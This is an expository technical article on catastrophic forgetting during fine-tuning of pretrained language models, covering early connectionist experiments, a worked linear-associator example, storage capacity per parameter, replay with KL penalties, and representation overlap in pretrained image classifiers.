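# Forgetting during fine-tuning of large pretrained language models

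## How further training can overwrite earlier learning, and how the loss is measured

Forgetting happens when later training makes a model perform worse on earlier data or tasks. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. It matters for large language models because developers usually take one that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further on something narrower, which often makes it worse at other things. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion adjustable numbers, facts about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about those authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell by 19.6 points, although the invented biographies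 had little to do with the test's content.

### The parts of a language model and the stages of its training

A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from a target. The learning rate sets the size of the steps.

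A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in its input embeddings, a table with one row of numbers (a vector) per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the vector for a pronoun can include information about the name it stands for. The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the output embeddings, a matrix with one row per token, turn the final vector into a score for each token, and the softmax function converts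 the scores into probabilities.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. Its product is a base model. Several kinds of further training can follow:

- Continued pretraining keeps the same objective and changes the text, usually to a single domain such as computer code.
- Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a question where a base model might merely continue it. It is one form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general name for training on target answers.
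- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The amount of forgetting varies a good deal with the training method. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, used 12 benchmarks to compare almost 30 combinations of model and further training. They found low to moderate forgetting in most of them, less than they had expected from earlier research.

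### Catastrophic interference in small networks

The problem is much older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 3 and 9 + 1, until it made no mistakes. They then trained it only on sums involving the number two. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, gives the later figures as 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. People forget old lists gradually when they learn new ones, so the network's abrupt forgetting alarmed psychologists who hoped to use such networks as models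 of memory.

Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network, with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and saw the same collapse. They then tested whether the network had completely lost the ones sums. After training it on the twos, they trained it on a mixture of the old ones and some new threes. Three passes raised accuracy on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%. That recovery proves little by itself, because over the first five passes the network did about as well on the threes. Over 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so some trace of the ones must have survived in the weights. Psychologists call this effect savings. French's review adds that later experiments found cases of forgetting without savings.

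Most early explanations started from how such networks store information. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes the memory of an event as a change in the strengths of a network's connections, with the changes from separate events added together in the same connections. This superposed storage lets a network generalize, because whatever many examples have in common adds up. It also means that changing the connections for one item affects the others, whereas deleting a file from a disk leaves other files intact.

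French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, claimed that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between internal representations. The extremes are a lookup table, which has no overlap, never forgets and cannot generalize, and a network in which every hidden unit takes part in representing every item. French measured the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller of each hidden unit's two activations and averaging these values over the units. For example, the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

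To test the claim, French taught a network with eight hidden units eleven associations, then a twelfth, and counted the training cycles needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The standard network needed 330 cycles on average. Adding a training step that pushed each item to rely mainly on two strongly active units reduced overlap and cut relearning to 53 cycles. With four favoured units, overlap rose again and relearning took 326 cycles, almost as many as in the standard network. The network was tiny, but French also observed that a single new item can wreck the old ones even when the network is far from its storage limit. If so, limited capacity is not the only cause of forgetting.

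### The mechanism in a linear associator

The simplest network that shows the effect is a linear associator, which has one layer of weights and no nonlinear step. With a single output, it multiplies each number in the input by its own weight and adds up the results, so that weights w and input x give the dot product w · x. Suppose the associator already gives the right output for an old input a, and training now turns to a new input b with target t. The error on b is e = t − w · b. A gradient step on half the squared error changes the weights in proportion to the error and to the input itself:

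new w = w + s e b

where s is the step size. The output on the old input was w · a. After the step it is

new w · a = w · a + s e (a · b)

The step on b therefore changes the output on a by s × e × (a · b), even though the step did not use a.

For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. With s = 0.5 and e = 1, the output on a changes by 0.3 if the cosine is 0.6 and stays the same if the cosine is 0. Theſize of the change depends on the overlap between the old and new inputs, the size of the error on the new input, and the step size. In the workshop summary *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French described the effect of the first two in networks with a hidden layer, where forgetting was worst when high overlap coincided with a large output error.

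Suppose the inputs are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are w = (1, −0.75). The output on a is 1, which is correct, but the output on b is 0 and its target is 1. One training step on b with s = 0.5 changes the weights to (1.3, −0.35), which raises the output on b to 0.5 and the output on a to 1.3. If training on b continues until its error disappears, the weights reach (1.6, 0.05) and the output on a rises to 1.6. A smaller step size would only delay this shift, because in a linear model the total shift on a depends on the initial error on b and the overlap between a and b.

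Yet the weights (1, 0.5) give the right output for both inputs. The associator could store both associations, but training on b alone led to different weights. Training that alternates between a and b does reach (1, 0.5), which is the idea behind replay, the mixing of old data into later training. Replay would not in general make room for a third association with an arbitrary target, because two weights cannot in general satisfy three targets, whatever the training order.

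The arithmetic network's input patterns overlapped heavily. Its designers coded each digit by three neighbouring input units, so consecutive digits shared two of the three. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 therefore shared five of their six active digit units, a cosine of 0.83, but required different answers. Overlap does no harm when both items need the same correction, because what the network learns from one then generalizes to the other.

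A transformer is not linear, but the same three quantities appear in a formula by Ren and Sutherland, restated in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), for how one small training step on one prompt changes the model's predictions on another. To a first approximation, the change is the product of the step size, an error term (the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target), a kernel, and a factor that converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The kernel compares the two prompts' gradients, measuring how far they would change the same weights in the same directions. In a linear associator it reduces to a · b. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis built on this formula, found that the kernel stayed fairly stable during training in an experiment on handwritten digits, and used a separate example to show the error term changing gradually.

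Prashant and colleagues used two of the quantities to prove that the rise in old-task loss from one step is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new data, plus a smaller term. The square root makes sense in the associator, where the loss is ½e², so the error grows as the square root of the loss. Overlap does not appear in the limit because the proof assumes the worst case over all old examples. The actual rise can be smaller than the limit, and the proof covers only plain gradient descent on networks with bounded inputs and weights.

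It did suggest a remedy that worked, which was to take smaller steps while the new-task loss is high and larger ones later. On the invented authors, Qwen3-4B then reached 83.3% accuracy, practically the same as before, and its average score on four general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points, whereas standard training had lowered it by 9.6. So step size matters more in a real language model than in the associator. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting in small models trained to the same new-task loss, though with diminishing returns and proportionately more steps. The likely reason is that gradients in a deep network shift as the weights change, so the path the weights take matters as well as their final values.

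### Measures of forgetting

The most direct measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on pretraining text, or on text like it. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0 nats; at 4%, the loss is about 3.2. This measure picks up small changes, but few people know how much forgetting a rise of 0.2 nats represents. Marek and colleagues therefore also convert the rise into lost pretraining. A model at 90% on their scale has the loss it would have had after pretraining on 10% fewer tokens. Loss falls very slowly late in pretraining, so even a small rise can cancel the improvement from a large share of the training.

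Benchmarks are easier to interpret, and most papers report the absolute drop in percentage points. Averages over several benchmarks can hide large differences between models. In the experiment with the invented authors, standard training lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by 9.6 points and Llama-3-8B's by 9.0. Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on MMLU and 9.4 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while Llama-3-8B lost 3.6 and 21.7. The measured loss also depends on which capabilities are tested. *CapTrack* (2026), which tracks many capabilities separately, found that instruction tuning on legal material reduced multilingual robustness by up to 29.4% in Llama models but changed it little in Gemma models.

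Even on a single benchmark, gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Harmon and colleagues count the questions that turn from right to wrong as forgetting, and count those that turn from wrong to right separately. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, then loses 90 of those and gains 90 others, its accuracy is still 60%, but by this measure it has forgotten 9% of the test. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of answers that were originally right, so the same loss is 15%.

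Lucky guesses complicate the count of forgotten answers on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many right answers were lucky and subtract the number that would change from right to wrong by luck alone. For a model that scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after fine-tuning, they attribute 10% of all answers to luck and subtract 3 points. This is probably too little, because if the model guesses afresh on the same questions each time, three quarters of those lucky answers will turn wrong, which makes 7.5 points with no change in knowledge.

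Answers also flip between right and wrong throughout training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) saved eight checkpoints per run and found that models answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. Comparing two checkpoints therefore mixes lasting loss with answers that happened to be wrong at the later one.

These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. The example below uses invented figures for a test of 100 questions with four options each.

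| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before further training | 50 | 80 |
| Turned from right to wrong | 9 | 11 |
| Turned from wrong to right | 4 | 4 |
| Right afterwards | 45 | 73 |
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 7 points |
| Relative drop | 10% | 8.75% |
| Share of earlier right answers lost | 18% | 13.75% |

The larger model forgets more by absolute drop but less by either ratio, and it ends 28 points ahead. The measures disagree partly because the smaller model had less to lose. By Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing, it could answer about 33 of the questions without guessing, compared with 73 for the larger model. A claim that larger models forget more or less than smaller ones therefore means little unless the measure is stated.

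None of these figures accounts for how much the model learned, and a model can forget less simply because it learned less. When Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a small fixed learning rate, the average loss on general benchmarks shrank from 9.6 points to 1.5, but accuracy on the new facts also fell, from 83.5% to 65.8%. To account for this, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, trained each model on a second task at many learning rates and recorded its accuracy on both tasks throughout training. The outer edge of the resulting points is the forgetting frontier, the best new-task performance the model can reach at each level of old-task performance. If one model's frontier lies outside another's, that model performs better on the new task at every level of old-task performance, and the choice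 of when to stop training can't explain the difference. Measuring the frontier takes many training runs, so most papers report a single point.

A model may answer a test question wrongly even when it has the knowledge to answer it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 3-point drop in commonsense reasoning that appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models tested. The drop looked like forgetting but came from the way the test elicited answers. Harmon and colleagues had the same problem with models trained heavily on code, some of which replied with a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a program. They acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the models still have.

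One explanation of forgetting is that the model runs out of capacity, so it can store new information only by overwriting old information. Another is that the model has enough capacity, but its stored knowledge overlaps in the weights, so an update for one item disturbs the rest. A third is that the knowledge survives further training largely intact, but the model no longer retrieves it when given the old task.

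## The view that forgetting depends on spare capacity

A network has a fixed number of weights, and each can store a limited amount of information. Suppose a model can store C bits in total, its old knowledge takes up K of them, and the new task needs another N. If K + N is greater than C, the model must lose at least K + N − C bits of old knowledge to learn the task, however carefully it is trained. N counts only new information, because the model needs just one copy of anything the new task shares with its old knowledge. On this view, whether a model can learn without forgetting depends on whether it has enough spare capacity. The argument is hard to dispute, but it matters in practice only if real models are nearly full.

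### Storage capacity in bits per parameter

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To measure how many bits a model can hold per parameter (weight), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. If the model gives a sequence the probability p, a compression program using its predictions needs about −log₂ p bits to store the sequence. If that is 100 bits, the model must hold the other 604.

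Morris and colleagues added up these savings over larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. On real text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full. They could still learn after that, but they lost some of the memorized detail as they learned patterns common to many passages.

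In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got a similar figure, 3.95 bits, from a network of 2.2 million parameters that they had first pretrained on Wikipedia text. The pretraining did not reduce the amount of random data the network could memorize, presumably because full fine-tuning could overwrite what the network had learned from Wikipedia.

The figure is lower for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

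At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 6 million parameters can store 12 to 24 million bits. Morris and colleagues measured 25 to 27 million bits in a slightly larger model, with 6.86 million parameters, which is near the top of that range per parameter. If the smaller model is pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 120 million tokens, it can store an average of 0.1 to 0.2 bits from each token. At 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens, it can store less than 0.00025 bits from each.

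These ratios do not measure how full the model is, because text is repetitive and a model can store a common pattern once. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the stored information from the length of a short message that would let someone rebuild a model of similar quality. A student model generates texts, a teacher model selects which of them the student trains on, and the message records only the selections. A selection takes few bits when the two models' predictions are already similar. For models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, the message came to roughly 1 bit per parameter. If that rate also held for a model with 6 million parameters, the model would be between a quarter and a half full. The true amount may be lower, because the method also counts information that the model learned early and later lost.

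In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2-to-4-bit range. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier studies, with up to 40,000 passes through the data, and found that the number of random facts a one-layer transformer could memorize grew exponentially with its width, the length of its internal vectors. They argue that earlier estimates were low because of short training and limited tuning. However, their models were very small, their largest dataset had only 49,920 facts, and they counted the embedding table separately, although it grew with the number of facts. Random facts need storage at least in proportion to their number, so if the exponential trend continued, the embeddings would have to hold most of the information. The 2-to-4-bit range is still a reasonable guide for whole models with ordinary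 training, though it may be low. Morris and colleagues also describe their figure as a lower bound.

### Replay as a test of capacity

A drop in performance does not by itself show that a model lacked capacity. The two-weight associator could store both its associations, yet training on the new one alone damaged the old one. Replay removes the forgetting that a model with enough capacity could have avoided. The forgetting that remains can be attributed to limited capacity, though imperfectly, since training may also fail to find a solution that exists.

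Marek and colleagues used replay in this way. They added a term to the training loss:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × replay loss

The number λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Their preferred replay loss is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the predictions of the model before fine-tuning, π, and those of the model in training, θ. At one position in a text it is

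KL(π ∥ θ) = Σ π(v) × ln(π(v) / θ(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and π(v) and θ(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to each. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the old model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, and the new model gives them 0.5 each. The penalty is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), about 0.08 nats. If the predictions on old text stay the same, the penalty is zero, however far the weights move.

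Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of each model before fine-tuning and sampled text from it. They prompted it only with a marker for the collection of text to imitate.

One can also train on this text with the ordinary next-token loss. Averaged over many samples, this pushes the weights in the same direction as the KL penalty, because the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on θ. In a small batch, the KL gradients are less noisy because the KL penalty uses the old model's probabilities for every possible token, while the next-token loss counts only the sampled token as correct.

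### Size and pretraining length in small models

The clearest evidence for the capacity view comes from experiments on a transformer with 6 million parameters. Marek and colleagues first pretrained copies of it on mixtures of English and Spanish, each with a different share of Spanish, until further training brought no improvement. No copy reached a low loss in both languages. The model was too small to learn both well. Forgetting cannot explain the result, because both languages were present throughout training.

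They then took two pretrained models of this size, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one on 17,000, and fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty. The lightly pretrained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The heavily pretrained one improved in Spanish only by getting worse in English, and changing λ only moved it along that trade-off.

The result matters in practice because developers often train small models, which are cheap to run, for a very long time. Marek and colleagues put compute-optimal pretraining, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget, at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. Some released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

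However, the two Spanish runs differ in more than spare capacity. The lightly pretrained model was worse at English to start with, so it had less to forget. The same problem affects a wider set of runs, which used models of the same size with various lengths of pretraining. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned each model towards a fixed loss in Spanish and tried many values of λ. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but those with the longest pretraining had not reached the target after 100 passes through the data. That looks like a shortage of spare capacity, although slow optimization could produce the same failure.

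Longer pretraining may also do harm without using up the model's capacity. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) proposes that a model draws on fewer of its stored vectors late in pretraining, so new information keeps overwriting the same ones.

Comparing models of different sizes avoids the problem of unequal starting points. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of several sizes to the same loss on the old text, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on the new text. The larger models forgot less. On the capacity view, this is because a larger model with the same loss has more room left. But Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from size and loss, and did not measure the information in any of their models.

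Qiu and colleagues, a group that overlaps with theirs, made part of the missing measurement. They found that the number of bits needed to describe a model at a given loss shrank as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. If so, a larger model has more space and needs less of it. Qiu and colleagues caution that some of the reduction comes from the extra computation larger models use in the compression. They did not measure forgetting, so the link between the number of bits and the lost English remains an inference.

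A second set of runs used general web text for pretraining and mathematical text for fine-tuning. Larger models again forgot less at equal pretraining loss, with or without replay. But replay reduced forgetting much more than size did, and a KL penalty with λ = 10 removed most of the forgetting. Bethune and colleagues had earlier fitted a scaling law to forgetting when fine-tuning includes some pretraining data.

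### Forgetting in models that have room

Replay doesn't add capacity to a model, so if it removes most of the forgetting, then most of the forgetting did not come from a lack of capacity. The clearest example is a transformer with 2 million parameters that Marek and colleagues trained on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). With standard training, the model lost the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. With replay examples that it had generated itself, it retained all four, so it had enough capacity for them.

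Models of the same size and loss can also forget different amounts. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of 6 million parameters at several learning rates, stopped each at a loss of 3.2 nats on English text, and fine-tuned them all to the same loss in Spanish. A higher learning rate in pretraining and a lower one in fine-tuning each reduced forgetting, with or without replay. These models had equal spare capacity as measured by size and loss, the only measures of it in the experiments. Spare capacity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for learning without forgetting.

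In a larger experiment comparing training methods, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Full fine-tuning learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the web text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and next-token replay led to slightly more. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more, so learning less does not guarantee forgetting less. However, every method used the same small learning rate, 0.00001, which may have suited LoRA worse than the others.

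Most of the runs in the paper used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only one experiment used a model with more than a billion. That experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The paper measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Standard fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered that average, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of the drop.

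The instruction-tuned model could supply its own replay text, even though its later training had taught it to answer requests and not to write them. Given only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages that resembled pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial or the first lines of a Python program. The KL penalty worked as well with the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, as with this generated text. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that it gave the model a second unfamiliar body of text to learn. The KL penalty only discouraged changes in the model's predictions on that text.

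Replay has also worked in larger models. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Qwen3-4B learned to classify opinions in Chinese text. Its average accuracy on four tests that the replay did not cover fell by 4.3 points without replay and rose by 1.1 points with self-generated replay. The gain on the new task was nearly 28 points either way. In a separate experiment on medical questions, replacing 59 of the 256 new-task examples with replay reduced the new-task gain from 1.17 points to 0.49. This may have happened only because the model saw fewer medical questions, not because old and new knowledge were competing for space.

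A small amount of replay can be enough to limit forgetting. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model trained repeatedly on the same reasoning solutions with one that saw them once. After further training, the first model lost 13.1 points more than the second, but a small amount of replay reduced the difference to 1.1 points. The best amount of replay also varies across parts of the old data. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjusted replay during training to favour the sources the model was forgetting most. Their method matched or beat carefully tuned fixed mixtures on the forgetting frontier.

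Replay can make a new task easier to learn, according to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026). If old and new data competed for scarce capacity, replay should make the task harder to learn. In models with 150 million parameters, mixing generic web text into fine-tuning lowered the loss on the new data by as much as having up to 1.87 times more of it. Those models had seen fewer than 30 tokens per parameter and probably had plenty of spare capacity. Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters had seen about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, by Morris and colleagues' figures. Yet when Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B on Basque, replay raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2%, with no sign that the generic text crowded out the Basque.

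Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested more directly whether capacity or overlap explains forgetting. They taught a language model between 1,000 and 1 million invented facts, each placing a location in a country. Some locations had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million locations named after real ones, its accuracy on real facts outside the training set fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale.

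The amount of new information was small and about the same in both cases. With some 200 possible countries, a fact of this kind carries fewer than 8 bits, so a million of them carry fewer than 8 million bits. By the usual estimates, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model in the study, could hold 3 to 6 billion bits. If the model had been full, the random identifiers should have displaced about as much old knowledge as the invented names did.

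In a related experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on real facts it did not yet know and added a KL penalty that kept its predictions close to those of an earlier copy. The penalty reduced the drop on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. The model therefore had room for both sets of facts. In the experiment with invented places, forgetting depended mainly on how closely the new names resembled the old ones.

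## The view that pretraining stores knowledge in separable form

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, teaching the model a million new facts did little damage when the new names resembled nothing it already knew. The separable-storage view extends this idea to pretraining as a whole. It holds that training on varied data spreads knowledge over directions that overlap little, so an update for one kind of content leaves most other knowledge unchanged. If so, a model could resist forgetting even with little spare capacity.

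Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers can train both with and without pretraining.

### Image classifiers with and without pretraining

This view began with the study that introduced the forgetting frontier. Ramasesh and colleagues pretrained three vision transformers and five ResNets on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories. Vision transformers process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, while ResNets, an older design, slide small filters across the image. Each network then learned two tasks in turn from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first task was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer, so training on the second could harm performance on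 the first only by changing the layers they shared.

The smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task while learning the second, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. In earlier work on such task sequences, a ResNet had lost close to 40% with ordinary training and 5% with replay. The largest transformer also learned ten tasks of ten classes each, one after another, and lost 1.8% per task on average.

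Larger models also had better frontiers on six other datasets, including pet breeds, car models and house numbers. The average error on the two tasks fell roughly as a power of the parameter count. The exponents ranged from −0.31, where doubling the model cuts the error by about a fifth, to −1.53, where it cuts it by about two thirds. These curves are based on only three sizes of transformer and five of ResNet, and they don't separate how well a model learned the tasks from how much it forgot.

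The effect of size fits both the capacity view and the separable-storage view, because a larger network has more room and more directions in which to keep things apart. Comparing pretrained networks with networks that had no pretraining distinguishes the two views better. Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets from random weights on the first task, then stopped the fine-tuning of pretrained ResNets early so that both groups had the same first-task accuracy. The pretrained networks still forgot much less. Size helped only the pretrained networks; without pretraining, the frontier was about the same for every network from 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters. A simple capacity account predicts that pretrained networks would forget more, since their earlier knowledge already takes up space.

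One weakness of this comparison is that the networks without pretraining needed 15,000 training steps on each task, while the pretrained ones needed at most 500. The pretrained networks' weights therefore probably moved much less during the second task. Pretraining may protect a network partly because it leaves less to learn, which does not require useful features to be stored separately. A pretrained ResNet with 42.5 million parameters reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only its output layer was trained, against 97% when all its weights were trained.

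Longer pretraining also helped. Ramasesh and colleagues compared copies of the middle-sized transformer taken after 50,000 to 250,000 pretraining steps and found that the frontier improved throughout. Pretraining without labels gave similar protection, and using only one sixteenth of the images still held the loss to about 3%.

This result and the Spanish experiments of Marek and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In those experiments, the heavily pretrained model could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. But the experiments measured the loss of what the model had learned in pretraining, whereas the frontiers show the loss of a task learned afterwards.

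### Overlap between internal representations

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) gives the theoretical reason to expect less forgetting from separate representations. It analyses a network whose internal layers stay fixed after the first task while the output weights keep learning. Such a network behaves like the linear associator, with internal activations in place of inputs, so the old outputs never change if every new activation vector is perpendicular to every old one.

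Complete overlap causes no forgetting either if the two tasks are identical, so forgetting should be worst when the tasks are moderately similar. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu tested this by blending the images and labels of a second task with those of the first in different proportions, and found that intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

To see whether pretraining reduces overlap, Ramasesh and colleagues compared the activations that images from two classes, A and B, produced in the last layer before the output. Their measure, trace overlap, is

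overlap(A, B) = Σ (a · b)² / √(Σ (a · a′)² × Σ (b · b′)²)

Here a and a′ are activation vectors for images of class A, b and b′ are vectors for class B, and each sum runs over all such pairs. The score is 0 when the vectors of one class are perpendicular to those of the other. If all the images in each class had the same vector, the score would be the square of the cosine between the two class vectors.

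In a ResNet with 42.5 million parameters, the average overlap between a class from the first task and a class from the second was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it. If each class were represented by a single vector, these scores would correspond to cosines of 0.95 and 0.68. With pretraining, the classes were more separate but still far from perpendicular. Part of the remaining overlap may come from activation common to all images, which the formula does not subtract.

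Overlap also fell with size in the pretrained networks of both designs, but showed no clear decline in those without pretraining. Vision transformers had less overlap than ResNets. These patterns match those of forgetting, and Ramasesh and colleagues offer overlap as a partial explanation. The evidence is correlational, because pretraining changed many things besides overlap, including how much the network still had to learn. The theoretical argument also does not apply directly, since it is simplest for tasks that share an output layer, and these tasks had separate ones.

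Overlap was high without pretraining because Ramasesh and colleagues measured it after the first task, when those networks had never been trained on dogs or ships and so had not been trained to represent them distinctively. The 2020 experiments suggest that such training matters. A network trained first to distinguish two kinds of object forgot more when it next learned animals than when it learned other objects. When the first task included both animals and objects, later training on objects caused more forgetting of the old object classes than of the animals. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu conclude that a network represents two groups separately only if its training has required it to distinguish them.

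They then added a third category, "other", to the first task and filled it with miscellaneous images. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from the first two classes, and it reduced forgetting on the next task. The experiment manipulates overlap almost directly, though the extra images also gave the network more to learn from. Pretraining on thousands of categories would have a similar effect on a much larger scale.

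*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent intervention study on language models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, reports that training on one task hurt another more when the two shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components and fine-tuning the rest improved performance on the other task by 2.05% to 84.34% compared with full fine-tuning. Some of the gain could come from letting fewer weights change, but the intervention still supports the claim that shared components cause forgetting in language models better than a correlation would. The study doesn't test whether pretraining reduces this sharing.

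### Separate directions in the weights

Activations give only indirect evidence of what a weight update will disturb. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the weights directly. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on different tasks and subtracted the original weights from those of each copy to get its task vector, the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. They added all the task vectors to the original model. If each change affects only its own task, the combined model should do every task about as well as the copy fine-tuned for it.

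The models were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, and the eight tasks included classifying car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. In the largest version, adding the eight task vectors raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 85.1%, about 89% of what the separately fine-tuned copies achieved. The smallest version reached about 77% of its copies' accuracy. Without pretraining, the smallest network averaged 48.5% accuracy when trained on single tasks, but adding its task vectors together gave only 5.5%, practically the same as the untrained network.

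Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that separate weight directions for separate tasks emerge during pretraining. This is probably the best evidence for the separable-storage view, because it concerns weight changes and includes a control without pretraining. Task vectors also combine in language models such as GPT-2 and T5. But the control networks learned the single tasks poorly, and they presumably moved much further from their starting weights. That distance matters because tasks interfered more even in the pretrained model when the researchers scaled the task vectors beyond their original length. Pretraining may have created separate directions, or it may have made the change needed for each task so small that the changes seldom interfere.

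In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that the task vectors for two tasks do not interfere if the tasks rely on entirely different internal features and the network behaves almost linearly near its pretrained weights. They also report that the columns of the weight matrices in a CLIP model are nearly perpendicular to each other, and treat this as a clue that the model has specialized features.

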